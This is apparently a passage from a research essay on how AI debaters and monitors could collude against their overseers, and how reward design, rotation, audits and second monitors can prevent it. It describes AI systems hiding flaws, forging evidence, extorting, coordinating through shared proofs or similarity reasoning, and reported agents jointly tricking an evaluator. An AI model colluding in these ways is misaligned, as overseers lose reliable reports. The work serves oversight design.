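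A known final debate removes the threat of punishment that could enforce a deal. Nobody can punish a debater for breaking the deal in the last debate, so both debaters do their job in it regardless of what happened before. Breaking the deal in the second-to-last debate then carries no penalty either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier debate. The argument requires both debaters to know exactly when the series ends and to trust each other to follow the reasoning all the way back, so a known final debate is a weaker safeguard than it seems.

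It isn't obvious what δ is for an AI system. A model that keeps no memory of earlier debates, and whose training rewards each debate separately, probably has a δ near zero. A deployed agent with a lasting memory or a budget that carries over could have a δ close to 1.

### Programs that read each other

A deal can hold without repetition if the parties can inspect each other before they act. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Suppose both debaters in the effort example submit a program that coasts if the other program is identical to it and works otherwise. Both coast and get 0.5. A debater that submits anything else faces an opponent that works, so it gets at most 0.4. Neither gains by switching, so the deal holds in a single debate with no outside enforcer.

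Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain a wide range of other outcomes. An outcome qualifies if the players can reach it through their own choices, including random ones, and each gets at least what it could secure if the others did their worst to it. In the effort example that minimum is 0.4, so the deal need not be fair. One debater could always coast while the other works a quarter of the time, which gives the first 0.4 and the second 0.575.

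An exact match is a fragile basis for a deal, since one extra space in either program would end it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that prove things about each other instead. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a proof, up to k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects unless it finds one. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, a DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

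Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other, provided k is large enough. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, which seems to lead to an endless regress. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, about 95% guessed that the search for a proof would fail and both programs would defect. The programs cooperate because of a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It says that if a system can prove the statement "if X has a proof, then X is true", then it can prove X itself. Let X be "both programs cooperate". If X has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. The system can prove this from the text of the programs, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate.

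A DUPOC's partner doesn't have to be a copy, or even use the same programming language. The result also holds with some randomness. If each program cooperates with probability q once it has proved that the other does so with probability at least q, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1. Searching through every possible proof would take far too long, but Critch and colleagues point out that the programs could try a known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. Two colluding systems could store such a proof for this purpose.

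The main obstacle for present AI systems is that cooperation has to be easy to verify. A DUPOC defects against any program it cannot analyse, and it is very hard to prove anything about how a large neural network will behave.

### Partial knowledge of the other system

Real systems usually have partial information about each other. A model might be able to send questions to another without seeing its internals, or know only that both come from the same company. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each program a belief, which assigns a probability to each program it might be facing. The program works out which of them it would cooperate with if it were sure of facing them, and cooperates if their probabilities add up to at least α, a number that measures its caution.

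Such information supports a deal only if it reveals what the other system will do. Suppose each debater can switch between coasting and working without changing anything its opponent sees beforehand. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the equilibria in which nobody randomises then have the same outcomes as in the original game, so both debaters work. For example, if a debater has watched its opponent only on test questions, an opponent that can tell tests from real debates can coast on the tests and work in the real debates. Partial information also makes proof-based programs exploitable, because a DUPOC may face a different program from the one it has proved things about.

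Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player scores 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 3 and the other player loses 1. Players chose from eight programs, including DUPOC, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. When the programs could read each other fully, some equilibria had full cooperation, some had mutual defection, and in one, both players cooperated with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, players chose DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs that scored higher became more common. Every population they started at random ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium.

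They next varied transparency, measured as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's information removes. With α at 0.8 and information about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. For less cautious programs, with α at 0.5, the threshold was only 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about the source code. With α at 1, only complete transparency made cooperation possible.

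The numbers depend on the eight programs, the payoffs and an assumption about an open problem in logic, so the pattern matters more to a designer. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but without a single clean threshold. The experiments did not use language models, though Duclaux and colleagues expect the same effect in frontier models.

### Copies and similar models

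Debaters that are copies of the same model may not need a promise to collude. If a debater knows that its opponent reasons exactly as it does, it can expect that either both will make an effort or neither will, and it prefers that neither does. Philosophers dispute this reasoning. Evidential decision theory supports it, because an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Under causal decision theory, the debater should ignore that correlation and make an effort, because its choice doesn't cause its opponent's.

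Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, express the evidential version as a formula. Let b be a debater's estimate of the chance that its opponent will make the same switch it does. If both are coasting, a debater that switches to working expects b × 0.4 + (1 − b) × 0.8. Once b reaches 0.75, this is no better than the 0.5 it gets when both coast. Above 0.75, honest work is also no longer stable, because a debater that switches from working to coasting expects b × 0.5 + (1 − b) × 0.1, which is more than the 0.4 it gets when both work.

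This is the same threshold as for repeated debates, because the debater again weighs getting 0.8 against ending up at 0.4. In repeated debates it ends up at 0.4 because its partner retaliates later, and here because its partner has made the same choice now. A prize of 5 again raises the threshold to 0.95.

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models behave this way. They had nine models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, ten times at each setting. When the prompt didn't mention how similar the model was to the other player, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. When it gave a similarity score from 0% to 100%, six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, and it never cooperated at the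 highest scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

The models' written reasoning suggests that those that cooperated did so because they thought it would benefit them. But they weren't careful about the evidence of similarity. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores based on random noise. When models judged similarity for themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they tended to conclude that the other model was very similar to them. Kundu and colleagues also cite an evaluation by Anthropic in which more capable models favoured evidential decision theory more. If that trend continues, cooperation based on similarity will become easier as models improve.

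The formula covers only games in which the players have the same options and payoffs, so it fits two debaters or two mutual reviewers better than an actor and its monitor. "Doing the same thing" has no clear meaning when one writes code and the other reports flaws. A monitor could still reason that a copy of itself in the actor's position would return a favour, but the experiments don't test this.

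Correlated choice also leaves an overseer little evidence, because the systems exchange no messages. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that shared training data and similar architectures can make systems appear to coordinate when they are not. An overseer that penalises every suspicious match will also penalise systems that agree because they are both right.

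### Whether capable systems can be kept from colluding

Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether a designer can block all these routes at once. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) argues that collusion is easy to avoid, even among superintelligent systems. He says systems collude readily when they are few and similar, communicate freely, watch each other over many rounds, can succeed despite a defector or two, and all know that these conditions hold. An overseer can create the opposite conditions by using many systems with different training and opposed tasks, allowing few channels between them, and letting a single critic's report spoil the deal. Drexler adds that much of this is good engineering anyway. Varied proposers and critics give better answers, and a fixed model that starts afresh on each question has no history with the others.

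In an online discussion of an earlier version of the argument, Yudkowsky replied that if twenty systems much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, people shouldn't expect their setup to prevent it. Each system could simulate a range of others it might be facing and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. Duclaux and colleagues later tested a similar threshold rule in small experiments. It worked when the programs knew enough about each other and failed when they didn't.

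*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives a reason to expect that very capable systems would know enough. It argues that some ways of reasoning are better than others, so all such systems would arrive at them independently, and each could predict the rest by looking at its own conclusions. If so, training systems differently would not keep b low for long. This is a conjecture about systems far more capable than those in Kundu and colleagues' experiment. It also requires more than a shared method of reasoning, since two good reasoners with different information or aims can reach different decisions.

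Yudkowsky's argument assumes that both AIs would gain from a deal. He granted that if their goals were exactly opposite, at least one might have a reason to defect, but he doubted that present training methods could produce goals so precise. For debate, much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a model trained to win also cares about anything else. If it cares only about winning and doesn't mind effort, a constant-sum reward leaves no joint gain, however intelligent the debaters are. The joint gain could be large if the model cares even slightly about some outcome outside the debate and the stakes there are large enough.

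Drexler's argument relies on the designer controlling what the systems know and whom they can reach. That control could fail without the designer noticing, for instance if the systems found an unplanned way to pass messages. Self-interest may not stop the systems from colluding either. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for others, which looks irrational for each agent individually. These agents shared a goal, so the incidents don't test Drexler's full arrangement, in which the systems have opposed tasks.

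Drexler also insisted in the discussion that the claim is only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one failed arrangement does not refute it. The logic is fair, but it is less useful to a designer, who needs to know whether their particular arrangement prevents collusion.

One commenter argued that large, carefully designed ensembles may resist collusion, but that two unconstrained debaters will almost certainly collude once they are capable enough. Involving more systems can make a deal harder to keep. If a deal needs twenty systems and each of the other nineteen independently goes along with probability 0.9, all of them do so only about 14% of the time. Kundu and colleagues likewise found cooperation much harder to get in a game with more than two players. But the calculation assumes that a single refusal breaks the deal and that refusals are independent, whereas twenty copies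 of one model may all refuse or all agree. In the discussion, Drexler accepted that for some purposes the overseer should count copies as a single source of information.

Adding parties can also create a joint gain that was not available to two. Moreno and Wooders describe a zero-sum game in which three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, the first two win a penny each and the third loses two. Otherwise the third wins two and the others lose one each. If everyone tosses a separate coin, the first two lose half a penny each on average. If those two share a coin that the third cannot see, they break even on average, at the third player's expense. Two debaters with constant-sum payoffs have no third player to exploit. The middle view is therefore too pessimistic about two debaters, unless they have interests outside the debate, and too optimistic about ensembles whose members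 are alike.

### Design choices and their costs

Rotation makes the same two systems less likely to meet again. In the effort example with a prize of 1, cheating gains a debater 0.3 now and loses it 0.1 in each later debate with the partner it cheated. With a fixed partner, a deal holds once the debater expects three further debates. In a pool of ten, where each debate brings a random partner, the debater meets the cheated partner only one time in nine, so it must expect 27 further debates for the deal to hold. To rotate systems, the overseer needs a pool that are all good enough for the job, and a reviewer new to a piece of software must spend time learning it or will miss flaws that a regular reviewer would catch.

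Rotation loses most of its effect if other partners learn of a betrayal, because they can all punish it and three further debates are again enough to sustain a deal. The overseer can prevent this by keeping its own records but removing names from what the systems see, and perhaps by having another model paraphrase the text so that style doesn't identify the author. However, paraphrasing may remove the detail that a flaw depends on, and the reviewer can no longer use an author's record to decide where to look. Anonymity could also backfire with models that reason from similarity, because a model that can't identify its partner may act as if the partner is like itself. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

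Short relationships lower δ directly. In the effort example, the deal becomes unstable if the overseer separates the pair after each debate with a probability above 25%, or above 5% when the prize is 5. Erasing the systems' memory of earlier debates has a similar effect. The drawback is that a monitor never learns which mistakes a particular actor tends to repeat, and someone has to rebuild the context each time. Short relationships don't prevent deals between programs that read each other's code or copies that choose alike, since those deals need only one meeting.

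Using different model families avoids having copies of the same model oversee each other. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that the rules for an AI agent could require its overseer to run on a different model, partly because models tend to score their own outputs too favourably. The second model may be weaker than the best one available, so it could miss enough additional flaws to outweigh the benefit of independence. Confidential work may also have to be shared with a second company. The independence is only partial, because models from different laboratories often make the same errors. Measuring how often two models fail on the same known flaws would help a designer decide whether to pay for the second one.

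Adding more critics from different families raises the chance that one of them breaks a deal, but it also causes more false alarms. If any one of twenty critics can stop a piece of work, and each independently objects to 2% of sound work, about a third of sound work gets stopped. The overseer then has to run a second check or require several critics to agree, and requiring agreement lets a smaller group of colluders block a report.

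Limiting what the systems learn about each other can hinder deals that rely on inspection. A system needs to see the work it is checking, but it seldom needs the other system's code, prompt or model name. Deciding whether to share the other system's reasoning is harder, because an actor's reasoning helps a monitor both find flaws and predict whether the actor would return a favour. Cross-examination poses the same difficulty, because a debater that can question a copy of its opponent could ask whether the opponent would reduce its effort if the debater did the same. The overseer could allow only questions about the disputed claim, but this might block some that would have exposed a lie. Hiding some information may not be enough, since the least cautious programs in Duclaux and colleagues' experiments needed very little.

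## Setting rewards when one model checks another

When a monitor finds a flaw, the actor is about to lose its stake and would give something up to keep the monitor quiet. Separating the actor from the monitor makes such a deal harder to keep, but they could still gain from it. The overseer can try to remove that gain through how it sets the monitor's reward. Economists have studied this problem since at least the 1970s, usually with a foreman, an auditor or a police officer as the monitor.

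### Tirole's model

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) studies a three-level organisation in which a principal hires an agent to do some work and a supervisor to watch the agent. In AI oversight, the principal is the overseer, the supervisor is the monitor and the agent is the actor. The agent dislikes effort, and the principal can't see how hard the agent works. The supervisor sees some evidence of this and reports to the principal, truthfully or not.

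In Tirole's main example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the factory owner sees only that the parts have arrived. A production engineer tests a sample and reports how many are faulty. The engineer can report fewer faulty parts than the sample contained but not more, because the worker could ask to see the faulty ones.

If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, paying the engineer a flat wage is enough to get an honest count. The engineer earns the same whatever the count, so he gains nothing by lying. The owner can then pay the worker less for each faulty part, just as if the owner had tested the sample in person. A flat wage is also the cheapest to offer, because the engineer dislikes risk.

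Hidden payments undo this. An engineer on a flat wage loses nothing by reporting a clean sample, so even a small favour from the worker can buy a clean report. Cutting the engineer's pay when faulty parts turn up, in the hope that the engineer will pass the penalty on to the worker, doesn't help either. The pair's income then depends only on the report, so they do best to report a clean sample every time and split the money, and the worker has no reason to take care. The owner gets no information however much they pay, and Tirole calls the supervisor "completely useless" in this case. The result is this bad partly because the pair settle their terms before the work starts, and partly because the owner never learns anything else about quality.

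The overseer has more options if the two models can bargain only after the monitor has found a flaw. Rewarding the monitor for unfavourable reports means it loses something by keeping quiet, and lowering the actor's stake leaves the actor with less to offer for that silence. Tirole (1986) assumes a supervisor that can hide evidence but not invent it. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008) point out in *Bribery vs. extortion* that such a supervisor is useful even if it takes bribes.

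A lower stake also weakens the actor's reason to work carefully. Suppose careful work avoids every flaw but takes effort equivalent to 3 units of reward, careless work always leaves one flaw, and the monitor finds 40% of flaws. If the actor's stake is D, it works carefully only if 0.4 × D is at least 3, so D must be at least 7.5. With a monitor that finds 60% of flaws, D can fall to 5. Better detection therefore reduces the reward needed to prevent bribery. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) makes a related point about company managers. A heavier punishment raises the bribe that a manager may offer the auditor, so the heaviest possible punishment isn't the best one.

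Another way to limit what a supervisor can sell is to give it a fixed total reward to divide among several agents. Tirole thinks this is one reason firms rely so much on promotions. A monitor that ranks five programs can't put all of them first, though it can still sell the top place to one program at the expense of the other four.

### The range for the monitor's bonus

The following rule sets the size of the payment for an unfavourable report. It is an original derivation, not one of Tirole's results. Let b be the monitor's bonus for reporting a flaw, D the actor's stake and k the transfer efficiency. Assume that the monitor and the actor make their deal after the check and can enforce it, and that it takes both of them to fake a flaw.

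If the actor and monitor hide a real flaw, the actor avoids a loss of D and the monitor gives up a reward of b. The actor can offer the monitor up to D, of which a fraction k arrives, so both can gain from hiding the flaw if kD is greater than b.

They can also fake a flaw in sound work, for instance by having the actor supply a doctored error log. The monitor then gains b and the actor loses D. The monitor can offer up to b, of which kb arrives, so faking pays if kb is greater than D. Neither deal pays if

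kD ≤ b ≤ D/k

With a stake of 10, the limits are as follows.

| Transfer efficiency (k) | Lowest safe bonus | Highest safe bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

When nothing is lost in transfers, the monitor must gain exactly what the actor loses, which makes their payoffs constant-sum. Published models with lossless bribes have the same result. *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021) derives a collusion-proof contract that pays the supervisor the agent's whole wage for a negative report. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) caps the supervisor's reward at the agent's stake, because the two could profit together from a higher reward.

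A bonus equal to the stake, D, is within the range for every k, so a designer who can't estimate k can use that. Mistakes about the stake matter more. Suppose the overseer sets the bonus at 10, but the actor also loses permissions worth 2 after a bad report, so D is really 12. At k = 0.9 the bonus should be at least 10.8, so the two models can gain by hiding the problem. At k = 0.5 it need only be 6, so 10 is still enough. The estimate of k should also come from deals with a similar stake, since *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) finds that the transaction cost of a side contract varies with the stake.

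If flaws differ in severity, the rule applies to each pair of possible reports. Suppose reporting a minor flaw lowers the actor's reward by 2, reporting a severe one lowers it by 10, and the monitor earns 6 for either report. If the monitor calls a severe flaw minor, it still earns 6, and the actor keeps 8 more. To prevent this, the monitor's bonus for reporting a severe flaw must be at least 8k higher than for a minor one.

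Rewards based on a reference score avoid the upper limit because they also penalise false alarms. Under the reward formulas for DeepSeekMath-V2, a monitor that gives full marks to a worthless proof earns 0 instead of 1, while the actor gains at most 1, so the pair gain nothing even at k = 1. If the monitor fails a sound proof, both lose. This protection holds only if the reference scores are right.

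### Evidence a monitor can forge alone

The bonus range assumes that the monitor can't fake a flaw by itself. Whether it can depends on the kind of evidence it reports. The monitor can hide hard evidence but can't forge it. An input that crashes a program is hard evidence, because the overseer can run the program on that input and watch it crash. The monitor can make a soft report, such as a warning that the code will be difficult to maintain, whether or not the report is true.

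If evidence is soft, any bonus gives the monitor a reason to invent flaws. The monitor can also extort the actor by threatening to invent a flaw unless the actor pays. If the stake is 10 and k is 0.5, the actor can offer a payment worth up to 5 to the monitor. With a bonus of 3, the threat is believable because a false report would earn the monitor 3, but the monitor can get more by taking a payment. With a bonus of 8, a false report earns more than any payment the actor can offer, so the monitor files it. A bonus large enough to stop the monitor from hiding flaws therefore leads it to make false accusations instead of extorting the actor.

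Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, analyse the same conflict in policing. In their example, the fine is $10,000 and the chance of detection is 11%, so without corruption people commit the offence only if they gain more than $1,100 from it. If the police take bribes of $7,000 instead of imposing the fine, an offender expects to pay $770. Innocent people also face a 3.3% chance of having to pay $7,000 to avoid a false charge, which costs them $231 on average. Offending therefore adds only $539 to what a person expects to pay, about half as much as it would without corruption. A corrupt monitor similarly reduces how much an actor benefits from working carefully.

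Rewarding officers for reporting violations reduces bribery, but it also encourages false charges and lets officers extort larger payments. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best reward may be low or high, depending on which problem is worse. They also find that the state should penalise false charges as heavily as possible but shouldn't penalise extortion. Penalising extortion either fails to stop it and costs innocent people more, or leads officers to file false charges instead.

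An overseer can likewise concentrate on penalising invented flaws. Suppose it rechecks a quarter of all reports, and a recheck always shows whether the flaw is real. With a bonus of 10, a false report earns 10 three times in four, or 7.5 on average. The penalty applies only one time in four, so it has to be at least 30 to cancel that gain. This method works only if the overseer can settle whether a flaw is real, which is a strong reason to make monitors attach evidence it can run or look up. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, found that the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor's report on an agent's effort is hard evidence.

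Much evidence falls between hard and soft. Khalil and colleagues give the example of a drink-driving test. A police officer can ignore a tainted blood sample, but replacing it with a clean one is much easier with the driver's help. In their model, the supervisor can hide evidence alone but can forge it only together with the agent. The principal sends the supervisor to investigate after a poor result, which may be due to the agent's laziness or bad luck. The supervisor finds proof that the agent worked, proof that it shirked, or nothing.

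If the supervisor finds nothing, the supervisor and agent have an incentive to forge proof that the agent worked. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor to report that it found nothing. But the supervisor can also collect that payment by hiding genuine proof of hard work, so it can threaten to do this to an agent that worked hard. Similarly, an AI monitor that earns more for answering "unclear" than for clearing an actor could threaten to withhold the test logs that would clear the actor.

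Khalil and colleagues find that the principal should never allow this extortion but may do best to allow some bribery, because a bribe acts as a fine for shirking, while extortion takes money from agents who did their job. Extortion also matters less when the agent has good alternatives, but AI systems seldom have them.

Soft reports can sometimes be useful. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) studies a supervisor that proposes a side contract without knowing exactly what the work costs the agent. To keep as much of the gain as it can, the supervisor accepts a deal that sometimes wastes part of it, and the principal can exploit this waste. A supervisor is useless if it knows the agent's cost exactly or knows nothing about it. If this carries over to AI systems, a copy of the actor may be a poor choice of monitor when the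 evidence is soft, because it may know the actor too well.

The economist Sandeep Baliga described a model in which soft evidence serves the principal as well as hard evidence does. Chiou's *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* examines how sensitive that result is to factors including the monitoring technology and the supervisor's career concerns. Baliga's model also lets an agent quit when threatened, as Khalil and colleagues note. An actor that could appeal to a human reviewer might have similar protection.

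### Deals struck before the check

A monitor can also agree not to look. This helps the actor, because a monitor that never found the flaw can't come back and demand more. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility and a cost of supervision to Tirole's model. The principal can ignore such deals if supervision costs little and is likely to produce information. Otherwise, the remedy is to widen the gap between the supervisor's pay for an empty report and for one that contains evidence.

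A small extension of the bonus rule shows why. Suppose a check takes the monitor effort worth 0.2, one submission in ten has a flaw, and the monitor finds 80% of flaws. Each check then has an 8% chance of finding a flaw, so checking is worthwhile for the monitor only if the bonus b is at least 2.5. If the stake is 10 and the two models agree that the monitor won't check, the actor saves 0.8 on average and the monitor loses 0.08b − 0.2. To make that agreement unprofitable, b must be at least 10k + 2.5. At k = 0.5, the lowest safe bonus rises from 5 to 7.5. At k = 0.9, it rises to 11.5, which is above the upper limit of 11.1, so no bonus is safe.

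The problem gets worse as the actor improves. If one submission in fifty has a flaw, the lowest safe bonus at k = 0.5 is 17.5, close to the upper limit of 20. The overseer could slip in submissions with known flaws so that the monitor finds flaws more often when it checks. It could also make checking less burdensome for the monitor, for instance by not penalising long reasoning.

Motivating the monitor to make an effort creates other problems, even when it has no deal with the actor. Tirole notes that if a supervisor is responsible for preventing mistakes, reporting one amounts to admitting that it supervised badly. A monitor that approved an early version of a program may have the same reason to overlook a flaw in the next version. A monitor that earns a bonus for each flaw it finds also benefits if the actor keeps making them. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* supports an older argument that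 enforcers paid for each detection may limit their enforcement, because strong deterrence would reduce their income.

The most damaging deals also set how carefully the actor works. Suppose careful work takes effort worth 3 units of reward to the actor and still leaves a flaw in 30% of tasks, careless work always leaves one, and the monitor finds every flaw. With a stake of 10, a careful actor under an honest monitor loses an average of 6 per task, 3 in effort and 3 in penalties. The two could agree that the actor will be careless and the monitor will report a flaw in only 40% of tasks. The actor then loses 4 instead of 6, and the monitor collects a third more in bonuses. Both gain without any transfer between them, however large the bonus is. If the stake were different, they could adjust the quota to match.

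The monitor here is like Tirole's useless supervisor. The overseer sees a plausible stream of reports and cannot tell that the work has got worse. But each time the monitor hides a flaw, it gives up a bonus it could claim by breaking its promise, so the deal holds only if the parties deal with each other repeatedly or something else binds the monitor.

To remove the gain from such a deal, the overseer needs evidence of quality that doesn't come from the monitor. Suppose it sets the bonus equal to the stake, runs an independent test of each original submission, and gives the actor and monitor a combined reward of S if the submission passes. Carelessness lowers the chance of sound work from 70% to zero, so it reduces the pair's expected reward by 0.7 × S and saves them 3, which means any S above 4.3 removes the gain. If the test is right only 75% of the time, S has to be twice as large.

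*Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information* (Angelucci and Russo, 2012) finds that such a reward can make even entirely soft reports useful, depending on when the supervisor joins. If the supervisor joins after the work is done, its behaviour can no longer affect the result. It then picks whichever bribe or threat benefits it most, and the principal learns nothing from its reports. If it joins before the work starts and can commit to a deal, it has a reason to promise the agent fair treatment, because an agent that expects extortion won't work hard and the project will probably fail.

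This is a reason for an AI overseer to assign the monitor at the planning stage and reward it partly for how well the finished program runs. But early contact also gives the two systems more chances to agree on something worse. Angelucci and Russo find no advantage in early assignment when monitors report hard evidence, so a monitor that reports crashes and failed tests could just as well be assigned later.

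### Adding a second monitor

A second monitor lets the overseer compare two reports on the same work. In Kofman and Lawarrée's prisoner's dilemma model, two supervisors check an agent at the same time, and both get hard evidence. If only one reports the truth, that supervisor earns a reward R and the other suffers a penalty P. The agent offers each supervisor a bribe B to hide the evidence. The supervisors' payoffs are below, with the first supervisor's listed first.

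| | Second reports | Second hides |
|---|---|---|
| **First reports** | 0, 0 | R, B − P |
| **First hides** | B − P, R | B, B |

If the reward R and the penalty P are both greater than the bribe B, each supervisor does best by reporting, whatever the other does. An agent with a stake of 10 can't afford to pay two supervisors more than 5 each, so a reward and a penalty just above 5 are enough. A single supervisor would need a reward of 10. The overseer pays the reward only when the reports disagree, so if both supervisors report honestly, its only added cost is the second check.

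The supervisors must not communicate, and Kofman and Lawarrée add that repeated dealings make collusion more likely. If the monitors are two copies of one AI model, both may hide the flaw because each expects the other to do the same. The scheme also needs verifiable evidence of which supervisor lied. Without it, a disagreement shows only that at least one report is wrong.

To save resources, the overseer might send the second monitor only some of the time. Kofman and Lawarrée show that raising the penalty to make up for rarer second checks can fail, however large the penalty is. If each supervisor expects the other to take a bribe, nobody exposes anyone and the supervisors are never penalized. The scheme fails both when the principal never tells supervisors whether they are first or second and when it always does.

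A reward can prevent collusion if the principal sometimes tells the second supervisor that it is second. That supervisor then knows that the first one hid something and that it can claim the reward. The agent has already paid one bribe and can't afford to match the reward. Suppose the stake is 10, a second check follows half of all clean reports, and the principal tells half of the second supervisors that they are second. By Kofman and Lawarrée's formulas, a reward of 9 with a penalty above 21 prevents collusion. An overseer could copy this by sometimes telling a monitor in its instructions that another monitor has already passed the work.

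An auditor that never takes bribes makes the problem easier. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. They find that the best contract may include random external audits. For AI systems, the external auditor might be a human expert.

Audits also widen the bonus range. Suppose an expert audits 10% of clean reports and always finds any hidden flaw, in which case the actor loses its stake of 10 and the monitor pays a penalty of 30. Hiding a flaw then saves the actor 9 on average and costs the monitor an average of 3 plus the lost bonus. Even at k = 1, a bonus of 6 is enough to make hiding unprofitable, so the overseer no longer has to match the bonus exactly to the stake.

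### When economists would tolerate collusion

Preventing every deal can leave the principal worse off than allowing some. Khalil and colleagues argue for allowing some bribery because the rewards needed to stop it would invite extortion. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) make a different argument in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*. Some auditors are honest without a bonus, but a principal that can't tell them from dishonest ones has to reward both for refusing bribes.

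For example, suppose the overseer loses 100 when a monitor hides a flaw, and a bonus of 10 would prevent the hiding. If 5% of monitors are dishonest, tolerating them loses the overseer an average of 5 per flaw, half the size of the bonus. If 20% are dishonest, the average loss is 20, and the bonus is the better choice.

Che and colleagues give a different reason to allow some collusion, which is that supervisors make mistakes. They model a team of two agents and a supervisor that sometimes gets a random signal about who worked. If collusion is allowed, an agent wrongly accused of shirking can pay to have the report corrected. This gives agents more reason to work, since a mistake is less likely to lose them their reward. Allowing some collusion is best when the supervisor's accuracy is middling. A very accurate supervisor should have a collusion-proof contract, and a very inaccurate one isn't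 worth using. The benefit of collusion disappears when there is only one agent. An AI overseer could probably get much of this benefit without tolerating bribes, by letting actors appeal against reports.

Kofman and Lawarrée's argument is weak if the bonus is training reward, which the overseer can issue for free. It applies better to bonuses of money or computing time. The arguments from extortion and mistaken reports apply more fully to training reward, because a larger bonus of any kind can produce more false accusations. But all these models compare average costs, and one hidden flaw in a critical system could cause losses far larger than the overseer's savings from tolerating collusion.

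## Setting rewards for debate and cross-examination

When one model checks another, the overseer has to tune the monitor's bonus until the two models have no joint gain to split. Debate with a constant-sum reward already meets this condition. Whatever one debater wins, the other loses, so they gain nothing overall by trading wins. This doesn't guarantee that the correct answer wins. That depends on the protocol, meaning the rules about who speaks when, who chooses the point in dispute and what the judge checks.

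### Why a lie should lose

Irving and colleagues compared debate to the game of Go. A complete argument for an answer is a tree of claims and counterclaims too large for any judge to read in full. But two strong debaters, like strong Go players, each steer towards the branch where they expect to win, so a single path through the tree shows who would have won overall.

In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater writes a large code change, and the other says that one function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second picks out one step, a call to an outside library, and says the library doesn't behave as claimed. The judge then only has to check which version of the library the company runs.

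If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little time can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The zero-sum reward gives each debater a reason to attack the other's false claims, so a lie loses as long as the opponent can find the flaw.

That condition often fails for debaters with limited computing power. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can locate the error, even if both know there is one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it arose without prompting in earlier experiments. It also makes a side contract harder to detect, because an opponent that has agreed to ignore a flaw looks just like one that can't find it.

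### Cross-examining independent copies

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids obfuscation by making the first debater write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. For software, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes a version of debate with cross-examination. Debater A reports a probability for each step, which B may dispute, and a random draw decides the step's result. For the draw, A asks an independent copy of B for a number between 0 and 1, and B asks an independent copy of A for another. The draw is the sum of the two numbers with any whole number dropped, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If either number is truly random, so is the draw, and neither debater can choose it alone. The step's result is 1 if the draw is no higher than A's probability, and 0 otherwise.

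If A's claim is true, A can win at least two-thirds of the time whatever B does. The judge's work doesn't grow with the length of the computation. But even in a favourable case, the formula requires the judge to draw tens of millions of samples for the disputed step, so the result is a proof of principle.

The protocol protects against one dishonest debater at a time. If B never objects, the last result in A's transcript becomes the verdict. Two colluding debaters could also rig the draws. If both debaters' copies always answered 0, every draw would be 0 and every step would come out as 1, even if all of A's probabilities were accurate. The overseer can prevent this by generating the random numbers itself, but it still relies on B to object.

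### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, nobody has to write out the full argument. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If neither of them can find an error, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it.

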